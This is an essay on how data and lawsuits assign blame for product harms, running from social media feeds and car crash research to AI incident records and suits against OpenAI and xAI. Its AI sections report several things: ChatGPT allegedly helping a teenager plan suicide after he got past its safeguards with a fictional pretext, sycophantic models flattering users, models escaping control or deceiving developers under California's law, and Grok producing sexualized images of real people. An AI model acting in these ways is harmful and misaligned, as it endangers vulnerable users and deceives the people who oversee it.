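In 2016 a Facebook researcher reported that the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of the times people joined extremist groups. The Wall Street Journal published the finding in 2020. The figure includes some people who would have found the groups anyway. To measure the effect of the recommendations, researchers have to change them for some users and not for others.

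The largest such experiment found little effect on people's politics. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to study 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users around the 2020 American election. For three months, some users saw the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. They spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw about half as much uncivil content but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political polarization did not change detectably.

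That result doesn't fully rule out the ranking as a cause. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the study, which made its ordinary feed look better than usual. People who switch to a chronological feed also keep following the same accounts, some of which they may have found through the old ranking.

*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026) supports this second concern. Gauthier and colleagues assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved toward more conservative opinions, but switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, and they kept following those accounts after switching to the chronological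 feed.

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's algorithmic and chronological feeds for 806 users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose for them, which weakens the claim that the feed simply gives people what they want.

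In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days in 2024. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect is modest, and nobody knows how long it lasts, but it came from reordering posts that other users had already written.

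### How much do users choose for themselves?

Audits of YouTube give more support to the companies. *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2021) examined the web browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found little sign that recommendations lead ordinary viewers step by step to extremist videos, as critics had claimed. People who watched far-right videos tended to read similar material elsewhere on the web, and they often reached the videos from outside YouTube. Chen and colleagues (2023) followed 1,181 Americans and found that most views of extremist channels came from a small group who already held strong racial or gender resentments.

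In a 2024 study, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to separate the influence of users' preferences from the influence of YouTube's recommendations. They built bots that first watched the same videos as a real person. Some bots then kept copying that person's choices, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations. The bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material on average, so people's own preferences must have been leading them to it.

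These are good reasons to doubt that the algorithm radicalizes innocent viewers. But the two later studies use data from after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to promote borderline material less, and all three concern political videos. They don't show whether autoplay keeps 13-year-olds awake or Instagram connects them with predators.

### Does social media harm teenagers' mental health?

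Researchers still disagree about this. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analyzed surveys of 355,358 teenagers and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being.

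A New Mexico judge concluded in 2026 that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of the state's youth mental health crisis. He relied partly on Zachary Ward's analysis of a state survey. Ward estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media, and that these children made up 21% of those with any such concern. By those figures, nearly half of all children in that age group had at least one concern, so Ward was counting much more than diagnosed illness.

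Ward adjusted for other factors in the survey. But depressed teenagers may also turn to social media more, and a survey taken at one time can't easily rule this out. Meta's experts testified that the research did not establish causation. The judge thought the experts had considered too little of the evidence. A civil court only has to find that a cause is more likely than not, so it can reach a conclusion before scientists do.

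Some of the best evidence of harm comes from Facebook's opening to one college after another from 2004. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared students at colleges that had Facebook with students at colleges that did not yet have it. They found that its arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, a small average effect. At the time, Facebook had no infinite scroll and no algorithm ranking a feed. They suspect that students felt worse because they compared themselves with others. If they are right, removing today's addictive features might leave part of the harm in place.

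Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Lubin quotes a 2017 email about research on heavy use, in which Adam Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, wrote that 1.3% of American users spending over 30 hours a week on it "sounds like a lot". If a platform badly hurts one teenager in fifty, the average for all teenagers will barely move. This resembles the dispute over problem gamblers and has the same difficulty, since the heaviest users may have had problems before they started.

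Evidence about particular features is thin. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* describes a small study in which participants spent about 21 fewer minutes a day on the sites when a browser extension removed infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations. Optional limits seem to do less. In 2023 TikTok began prompting teenagers to enter a passcode if they wanted to continue after 60 minutes of use in a day. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024.

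### Section 230 and design claims

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts. If a user posts a lie about his neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue him but generally can't sue Meta. This protection is why plaintiffs had such trouble taking social media companies to trial.

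To avoid Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, plaintiffs sue over what the company itself did. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) explains that the state sued over Meta's statements and product design, and deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents claimed that a Snapchat filter displaying a user's speed encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast before a fatal crash. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case proceed because the parents' complaint did not depend on anything another user had posted.

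Feeds are harder to classify, since infinite scroll and autoplay have no effect without posts to show. In June 2026, a federal judge ruled that Section 230 protected Meta from states' claims over these features, notifications and like counts, according to Quartz (2026). State judges in Los Angeles and New Mexico let similar claims go ahead.

In 2024 the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a "blackout challenge" video to her. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not cover. But if a platform's ranking of content is its own expression, the First Amendment may protect it as free speech.

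In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that restricts personalized feeds for minors without parental consent (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). He reasoned that the companies merely predict what a user will watch. The Next Web's *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* gives his example: a platform shows someone cat videos because it expects him to watch them, even if its executives have no opinion about cats. A critic at the think tank AEI objects that minors have a right to receive lawful speech, and that if the predictions are accurate, they want to receive it.

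By Davila's reasoning, the more the companies insist that a feed only reflects what users want, the harder it is for them to claim the feed as their own editorial judgment.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube in ways that fostered addiction. It awarded $6 million, half in compensatory and half in punitive damages, to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley or K.G.M., who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later. Meta has to pay 70% and Google 30%. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial.

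The plaintiff's lawyers compared the apps to a "digital casino", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The companies pointed to abuse and family problems in her childhood, and noted that her own therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The jurors had to decide whether the platforms' design was a substantial factor, not whether it was the only cause, and they found the companies negligent by a vote of 10 to 2.

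Judge Carolyn Kuhl upheld the verdict on June 9. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Meta's design features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026) reports that both companies appealed in July. YouTube also argues that it is not a social media platform.

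### New Mexico's two trials

New Mexico's first trial concerned deception. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

In the second trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, the legal theory Chicago once tried against gun makers. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop its emissions but should not shut down. On August 6, Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution.

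He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment, and to follow new rules in New Mexico for five years. Meta may not recommend a minor's account to an adult who isn't already connected to it. It must hide like counts from minors by default and stop sending them most notifications at night and during school hours. Minors may spend at most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or about three hours a day. That limit won't affect most teenagers, but the most active 1% in New Mexico had been spending more than 30 hours a week, or about 130 hours a month.

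Biedscheid did not order Meta to change infinite scroll, autoplay or how it ranks posts, though he agreed that these features encourage compulsive use. He thought that changing how Meta displays posts would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. Competitors use the same features and were not in court, so an order against Meta alone might just send teenagers to other apps. He also found the state's proposals for the algorithm too vague to enforce, and compared them to putting a factory in receivership.

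Biedscheid had already ruled that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the nuisance claim. The two positions are compatible if a court may hold a company responsible for the effects of its design but may not dictate how it presents other people's posts. Still, it is odd that he relied on disclosure and education for the features he considered most closely tied to content, including a weekly banner that links teenagers to safety information, since similar messages have done little for gamblers.

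New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, welcomed the judgment but blamed outdated federal laws for its limits, according to *New Mexico Attorney General lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (Lohmann, 2026). Meta said it would appeal. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in October a judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion in a separate case about privacy and content moderation.

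### The settlements

After the Los Angeles verdict, companies began to settle. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) describes a series of settlements.

- In July TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled with the plaintiff in what would have been the second Los Angeles trial, and the plaintiff then dropped the case against Meta.
- In August Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general.
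- In September TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million.
- By November 2 all four companies had settled with two teenagers whose cases were about to go before a single jury.

Settlements are not admissions of liability and set no precedent. The Los Angeles cases were meant to test how juries would decide thousands of similar claims, and each settlement removes one test. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor whom Bansal interviewed, thinks the companies have decent defenses because it is hard to prove that a specific feature harmed a specific person. He believes they are settling even cases they might win, to avoid the risk of a massive verdict.

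### Europe's approach

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their own design creates. Regulators can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for violations, without waiting for an injured teenager to sue.

In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke EU law. The Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalized recommender system, and considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and change its recommendations. TikTok called the findings false and meritless. Companies can contest preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

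The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that would address addictive design in consumer products more broadly. Industry-wide rules would avoid one of Biedscheid's difficulties, since no company would have to give up infinite scroll while its competitors kept it.

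## Did injury records shift blame from users to products?

Injury records helped shift blame from drivers to cars, but the change was slow and also owed much to lawsuits, regulators and a scandal. The records were most useful when they described the injury as well as the accident. For example, a police officer might record that a driver caused a crash by running a stop sign. If a doctor added that the driver died because he was thrown out through an open door, the carmaker would know what to fix.

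In the first half of the twentieth century, hardly anyone collected the second kind of information. Sleet, Dahlberg and colleagues write in *Injury Prevention, Violence Prevention, and Trauma Care* that many public health officials thought nobody could predict or control injuries, so scientists had no reason to study them.

### How much force can a body survive?

Hugh De Haven was training as a military pilot in 1917 when his plane collided with another in midair. He was the only survivor. Ramsey (2015), in *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)*, writes that De Haven spent the rest of his service collecting the bodies of crash victims, and came to believe that engineers could have removed many of the things that killed them. At the time, most people attributed survival in an air crash to luck.

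De Haven became an inventor, and took up the subject again after he saw a car accident in 1935. He dropped eggs onto foam from a height of ten feet. Then he collected newspaper reports of people who had fallen from buildings and lived, and in 1942 he published an analysis of eight such falls. The height of a fall matters less than one might expect, because the force also depends on how far the body travels while it stops. Ignoring air resistance,

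average deceleration (in multiples of gravity) = height of the fall ÷ stopping distance.

Someone who falls 60 feet and stops within 6 inches undergoes about 120 times the force of gravity. If they land on loose rubble that gives way by 3 feet, the force is about 20 times gravity. A dashboard that bends a few inches protects a driver's head in the same way.

The eight survivors show that the body can withstand far more than engineers had assumed, although they can't show how often such falls kill people. New York's chief medical examiner objected in 1941 that no two people were alike, so nobody could generalize about injuries. De Haven responded by recording a large number of crashes on a standard form at Cornell University's medical college from 1942 to 1954, starting with aircraft crashes.

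Most authorities put the limit of human survival in a crash at 18 g. If they were right, stronger seats would have been pointless, and manufacturers built military cockpits to withstand only that much. Spark's history of John Paul Stapp's experiments describes accident reports that didn't fit this limit. Some Navy pilots had walked away from violent crashes, while others had died in mild ones when a seat broke loose or a harness failed. Stapp, an Air Force doctor, tested the limit on himself by riding a rocket sled that braked abruptly, and by August 1948 he had survived 35 g. His tests led to a new strength standard of 32 g for aircraft seats.

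Stapp was healthy and tightly strapped in, so we can learn little from his rides about what an elderly passenger without a belt could survive. He also worked on car safety. Time's *The Fastest Man on Earth* reports that the Air Force lost about 700 men in plane crashes in one year and 628 in car accidents. Stapp began crashing salvaged cars with dummies inside into walls, and recommended safety belts, padded dashboards and door locks that would hold in a crash.

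### The danger of being thrown clear

Cornell's researchers, who had started to study cars as well as aircraft, found that people were safer staying in the car during a crash than being "thrown clear" of it. Many drivers believed the opposite.

After each crash that injured someone in a car, police in 14 states and Minneapolis filled out a special report and photographed the car, and doctors described the injuries. Tourin used these reports in *Ejection and Automobile Fatalities* to study 7,337 people in 3,261 cars. Of those thrown out through a door, 12.1% died, compared with 2.5% of those who stayed inside.

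That comparison exaggerates the danger, because violent crashes are more likely both to throw people out and to kill them. Tourin therefore compared people who had sat in the same seat in crashes of similar severity. For example, in moderately severe crashes, 6 of the 578 right front-seat passengers who stayed inside died. At that rate, about 1 of the 115 who were thrown out would have died, but 14 did. Across all seats and severities, Tourin expected 53 deaths among the ejected and counted 121. Preventing ejection would have prevented 68 of the 268 deaths in the sample, or about a quarter. Researchers judged severity partly by the damage to the car, so some of the difference may still reflect worse crashes.

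In *How To Cut the Highway Toll in Half*, Bross accepted that a driver may be responsible for an accident. But he thought the driver's behavior had little influence on what happened next: "After the accident starts, psychology leaves off, and physics and biology take over." He compared attempts to end road deaths by exhorting drivers with attempts to end plagues by exhorting sinners.

Carmakers responded to Cornell's findings by fitting stronger door locks to their 1956 models. Garrett's *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Door Locks on Pre-1956 and Post-1955 Automobiles* compared 8,606 older cars with 5,529 newer ones. In similar crashes, the newer cars' doors opened 33% less often, 40% fewer people were thrown out, and dangerous or fatal injuries fell by 12%. Garrett estimated that the new locks would save about 1,800 lives a year once every car had them, roughly a third of what a perfect lock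 could save. The study may understate the benefit, because its data left out crashes in which the lock kept everyone inside and nobody was hurt.

Bross was less impressed, estimating an improvement of only about 25% in rollovers, where ejection did the most damage. The locks had done well in the laboratory, but carmakers had introduced hardtop styling at about the same time, which weakened the roof's support and let the frame twist further.

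In *Ejection*, Huelke and Gikas (1966) investigated 139 fatal accidents and found that ejection was still the leading cause of death. They attributed 48 of 177 deaths to it and estimated that seat belts would have prevented 80% of those deaths. The same injuries could therefore support either a stronger door lock, which requires no effort from the driver, or a campaign to make people buckle up. To choose between them, officials also needed to know what drivers would do. Garrett reports that only about 3% of 54,000 cars in a set of Californian crashes had belts, and that only a third of people with a belt available were wearing it.

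### Haddon's matrix

William Haddon turned this work into a general theory. In the early 1960s he and the psychologist James Gibson independently concluded that nearly all injuries are directly caused by energy reaching the body in amounts it can't withstand. Heat causes burns, for example, and mechanical energy fractures skulls. Haddon compared energy to the malaria parasite and the car to the mosquito that carries it. Just as doctors can fight malaria without changing how people behave around mosquitoes, engineers can prevent injuries by intervening anywhere between the source of the energy and the body.

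Haddon listed the possible interventions in a table, now called the Haddon matrix, with a row for each phase of an event and a column for each thing one could change. His example was an industrial machine that catches a worker's hand.

| Phase | Worker | Machine | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Train workers to avoid injury | Shield the moving parts | Supervise better |
| During | Don't hire people who are easily injured | Shut off automatically when it catches someone | Install alarms that others can set off |
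| After | Teach workers what to do when hurt | Provide an emergency release for a trapped hand | Provide emergency care and rehabilitation |

Heinrich, the insurance man who wanted "disregard of instruction" recorded as the cause of an accident, would have directed attention to the top left cell. The automatic shutoff helps even if the worker did disregard an instruction. But Haddon presented the matrix as a way to find options, which people then have to compare by cost and effect, so it doesn't prove that the machine is the best thing to change. Some of his own entries are unattractive. For example, an employer who refused to hire easily injured people might well be breaking the law today.

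### The federal systems

When President Johnson signed the 1966 safety laws, the United States had no complete record of how people died on its roads. Weingroff quotes him complaining that the country knew how to bring men home from space but not whether faulty brakes, soft shoulders, drunk drivers or deer caused more accidents.

NHTSA created the Fatality Analysis Reporting System in 1975, partly to find out whether its vehicle standards worked. The system covers every crash on a public road that kills someone within 30 days. Analysts in each state code more than 170 details from police reports, vehicle registrations, death certificates, toxicology tests and other records, according to NHTSA.

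One product change that drew on these records was electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. In a 2004 study, Dang compared vehicle models before and after they got the system. Her baseline was multi-vehicle crashes, which the system should affect less. Fatal single-vehicle crashes were about 30% less common in cars with the system and 63% less common in SUVs. In 2007 NHTSA required the system in all new cars and light trucks by the 2012 model year.

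The Consumer Product Safety Commission's National Electronic Injury Surveillance System also covers nonfatal injuries. About 100 hospitals report the product involved, the diagnosis, the injured body part and a short account of what happened. The commission uses this sample to estimate national totals.

These records showed that around 1990, more than 20,000 small children a year were going to emergency rooms with baby walker injuries, mostly from falls down stairs. Warning parents to watch their children has limited effect because a child in a walker can reach the stairs in seconds. Under a voluntary standard from 1997, manufacturers began making walkers wider than a doorway or adding parts that grip the floor at the edge of a step. Sims and colleagues (2018) found that walker injuries fell by 84.5% between 1990 and 2003. Walkers also became less popular, so the drop can't be attributed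 entirely to the new design.

Both systems can still reproduce the old emphasis on users. Much of what the fatal-crash system records about causes comes from police officers, who are trained to look for traffic violations. An officer can easily note that a driver drifted out of his lane, but can rarely tell whether a different car would have stayed on the road. If Dang had counted the causes police recorded, many of the crashes she studied would have looked like drivers losing control. She learned more by comparing deaths in cars with and without the equipment.

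### Gun injuries

Federal research on gun injuries started later than research on car crashes, and Congress soon discouraged it. In 1993, researchers funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that people who kept a gun at home were more likely to be killed there. The National Rifle Association considered the agency's work propaganda and lobbied against it.

In 1996 Congress passed the Dickey Amendment, which barred the CDC from using injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". The amendment did not forbid research, but Congress also redirected $2.6 million of the injury center's budget to other work, exactly what the center had spent on gun research the year before. Officials took this as a warning against funding gun research. Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a gun-control group, later calculated that the CDC's spending on the subject had fallen by 96%.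 In 2012 Jay Dickey, the former Arkansas congressman for whom the amendment was named, called for more research and cited traffic safety as the example to follow.

Some data collection continued. The National Violent Death Reporting System began in six states in 2002 and expanded to every state by 2018. It combines death certificates with reports from coroners and police, so researchers can study the weapon and the circumstances of a killing or suicide together. It has fields for a gun's make and caliber, but police reports often leave these out.

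In 2018 Congress clarified that the CDC may study the causes of gun violence, and starting with the 2020 budget it provided $25 million a year for such research, shared between the CDC and the National Institutes of Health. In April 2025, the Trump administration laid off many of the injury center's staff, including people who worked on violence prevention and on a wider version of the emergency-room system that also covered injuries unrelated to consumer products. The administration also proposed abolishing the center. Congress kept it in the 2026 budget, but funding alone doesn't restore the expertise lost in the layoffs.

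### Did the data force companies to change?

The 1956 door locks are the best evidence that data alone can change a product. Carmakers installed them without a federal standard or a scandal, two years after Cornell reported on the danger of ejection. Ford and Chrysler had helped pay for the research, which may have made them readier to accept it. But a stronger lock was cheap, and buyers couldn't see it. Bross thought carmakers who put safety ahead of style would need a law to protect them, because small differences in price or looks could lose them sales.

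Data alone was not enough to bring about more expensive changes. Nader drew on crash research, including Cornell's, in 1959, but Congress did not act until 1966, after Johnson had proposed a bill and GM had disgraced itself by investigating Nader. The national record of fatal crashes began nine years after the law passed. Judges could also look at the same facts and disagree, as the courts in *Evans* and *Larsen* did over whether a car must protect its occupants in a crash.

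Sleet and colleagues credit federal standards based on Haddon's approach with saving an estimated 328,551 lives from 1960 to 2002. This overstates the standards' effect, because NHTSA describes the number as covering vehicle safety technologies whether or not a standard required them.

The case of guns supports a similar conclusion. The loss of research money made it harder to study which changes to guns or laws might save lives. But the Consumer Product Safety Commission already had no power over guns, so it could not have ordered a safer pistol even with excellent data.

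Injury records were therefore more useful for deciding what to change and checking whether the change worked than for making a company act. Lawsuits can also produce the data, as when New Mexico's case revealed Meta's internal figures on groomers.

### AI incident records

Records of harm from AI are at an earlier stage. The largest public collection is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that began in November 2020 and relies mostly on news reports. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, counted more than 1,200 incidents in it. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs another collection, also based on news reports.

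Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed more than 200 incidents and identified six ways AI leads to harm. She then checked these categories on a random sample of another 200 incidents.

| Mechanism | What happens |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a system for a harmful purpose |
| Misuse | A user does deliberate harm with a system that its developer meant for something else |
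| Attack | Someone hacks or manipulates the system |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, malfunctions or gives biased results |
| Failure of human oversight | A person supervising the system doesn't catch its mistake |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but does damage in that setting |

Hoffmann classes the first three as intentional harm and the others as unintentional. This makes it harder to blame every incident on someone abusing the technology, and AI failure is the most prominent mechanism in the database.

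Hoffmann describes car crashes in which a driver-assistance system handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. Recording only the last error would put the blame on the driver for not steering away. Hoffmann's category for human oversight also covers the design of the handover, and she cites NHTSA's finding that manufacturers' design choices contributed to drivers' inattention.

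The line between intentional and unintentional harm is often unclear. When someone makes a fake nude image of a classmate, outsiders may not know whether the app was built for this or the user misused a general image generator. Hoffmann treats borderline harms as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise, because outsiders rarely see how a company made its decisions. She also warns that the database doesn't show how common each kind of harm is, since journalists prefer striking stories.

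Governments have started to require reports from the companies that develop the most capable models.

| Place | Start | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours |
| European Union | August 2025 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice specifies 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

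These laws cover more than misuse. California's law applies when a model escapes its developer's control and injures someone, and in some circumstances when a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards. But the laws leave out many ordinary failures. The AI Incident Database lists at least eleven wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, which usually uses specialized software rather than the large models these laws cover. Europe has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems.

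### What the AI records lack

Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from a list of incidents. Traffic researchers divide deaths by miles driven:

rate = number of incidents ÷ amount of use.

Suppose one AI system is involved in 30 incidents over 300 million tasks and another in 10 incidents over 20 million. The first has three times as many incidents in total, but the second has five times as many per task. Developers know roughly how much people use their systems, but the reporting laws generally don't require them to publish the figures needed for this comparison. Without those figures, the 279 incidents added to the database in the first part of 2025 could reflect more dangerous AI, more people using it, or more attention from reporters.

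The records also have no standard way to code causes, and the databases and laws each define incidents in their own way. A useful report would include what the user asked for, what the system did, which safeguards were active and what could have limited the damage afterward. Investigators could then record a user's bad intentions and a weak safeguard in the same incident, just as Haddon's matrix can include both a careless worker and an unguarded machine. Any such system will miss some harms. Haddon suggested defining an injury as damage that appears within 48 hours, but a student who relies too much on AI may lose skills over years without any single event to report.

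Independent reporting may be the hardest part to arrange. Ford and Chrysler helped fund Cornell's research, but police and doctors supplied the reports, so neither company could decide which crashes counted. Under the new AI laws, the developer usually holds the logs, judges whether an event meets the legal definition and writes the report. California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking their reports.

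A case from Arkansas shows why outside checks matter. The state used an algorithm to set disabled people's home care hours, and it cut some people's hours drastically though their health had not changed. Hoffmann reports that the software had miscalculated for more than 19% of people in the program. Despite continuing complaints, neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to look.

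## Do AI developers emphasize misuse over the failures of their own systems?

OpenAI has blamed a user's misuse in court, and xAI has done so in public. But nobody has measured whether AI developers in general emphasize misuse over their own systems' failures, and several developers have published detailed evidence of those failures.

People who study AI risk use "misuse" for harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, such as by having a chatbot write a scam. They use "misalignment" for a system pursuing aims or taking actions that neither its developer nor its user intended. Product liability law uses "misuse" more broadly, for almost any use the maker didn't intend, so a lawyer can accuse someone of misuse even if they meant no harm to others.

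### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, according to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*. He died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, design defects and failure to warn. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking help and assisted him in planning his death.

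OpenAI responded to the allegations on November 25, 2025. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* quotes its argument that, if anything can be called a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI cited its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent and prohibit bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards or using it for self-harm. The terms also state that people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk".

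OpenAI also disputed that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said Adam had reported suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used the chatbot, and had told ChatGPT that people he asked for help ignored him. ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and people he trusted more than 100 times, according to Carrier Management (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said the family's complaint quoted his chats selectively.

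The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The parents say their son got past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was writing a fictional character. They also say OpenAI had instructed the model to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. If they are right, OpenAI's own instructions made it easy for Adam to get around the safeguard.

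The argument about misuse depends heavily on what OpenAI could have foreseen. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defense only if it was the sole cause of the harm and so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have expected it. Less extreme carelessness can reduce the damages. A company that bans using its chatbot for self-harm, and trains it to give out a crisis line, evidently expects some suicidal people to use it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate came out after Adam's death, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI knew at the time.

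The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, because they show that a safeguard was working at least some of the time. But the parents' original complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content and that no conversation ended as a result. If both numbers are correct, a jury would have to decide whether it was reasonable to keep repeating a warning that was not working.

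The filing is weak evidence of what OpenAI generally believes about its products, because defense lawyers plead every argument they might later need. OpenAI's answer also relied on Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for other people's posts and may not cover text a chatbot writes itself.

### The other lawsuits

In February 2026, a California court grouped the Raine case with other claims that ChatGPT had caused psychological harm or death. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports 12 cases at that point. By December 1 there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

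A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software-based service", which would put it outside the strict rules on defective products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case over the suicide of another teenager, a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot as a product because the mother's claims concerned specific design features. Character Technologies had argued that its chatbot was a service and that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment, and neither defense requires the company to blame the user.

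A woman has made a different kind of claim against OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI answers that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (summarized in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This defense resembles the gun makers' argument more closely, since a third party committed a crime.

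On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as deception. The states say OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

In the part of their suits about design, the states say that some of OpenAI's models were sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and that they imitated human emotion. They say OpenAI did this to make people use ChatGPT more and depend on it. OpenAI had acknowledged a problem of this kind in the spring of 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It said that training the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had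 probably made the model more agreeable. That update came out two weeks after Adam Raine died, so it can't have affected him.

The charge of deception makes it harder for OpenAI to blame users. A user who breaks the terms of use may share the fault for their own injury, but their conduct doesn't affect whether OpenAI's statements to parents were true. New Mexico won its first trial against Meta on a similar theory. The states also point out that some of ChatGPT's safeguards are easy to get around, which they treat as a reason not to call the product safe. OpenAI treats getting around the safeguards as a breach of contract by the user.

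In court filings, OpenAI has blamed user misconduct in at least one prominent case, alongside several other defenses. The filings don't show that AI companies rely on this defense more than other defendants do, and they provide little evidence about harms that never reach a court.

### Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had once sued, estimated from a sample of the images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

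Musk and X first responded by threatening users. On January 3, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and X's safety account gave a similar warning the next day. On January 14, Musk added that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images" and acts only on users' requests.

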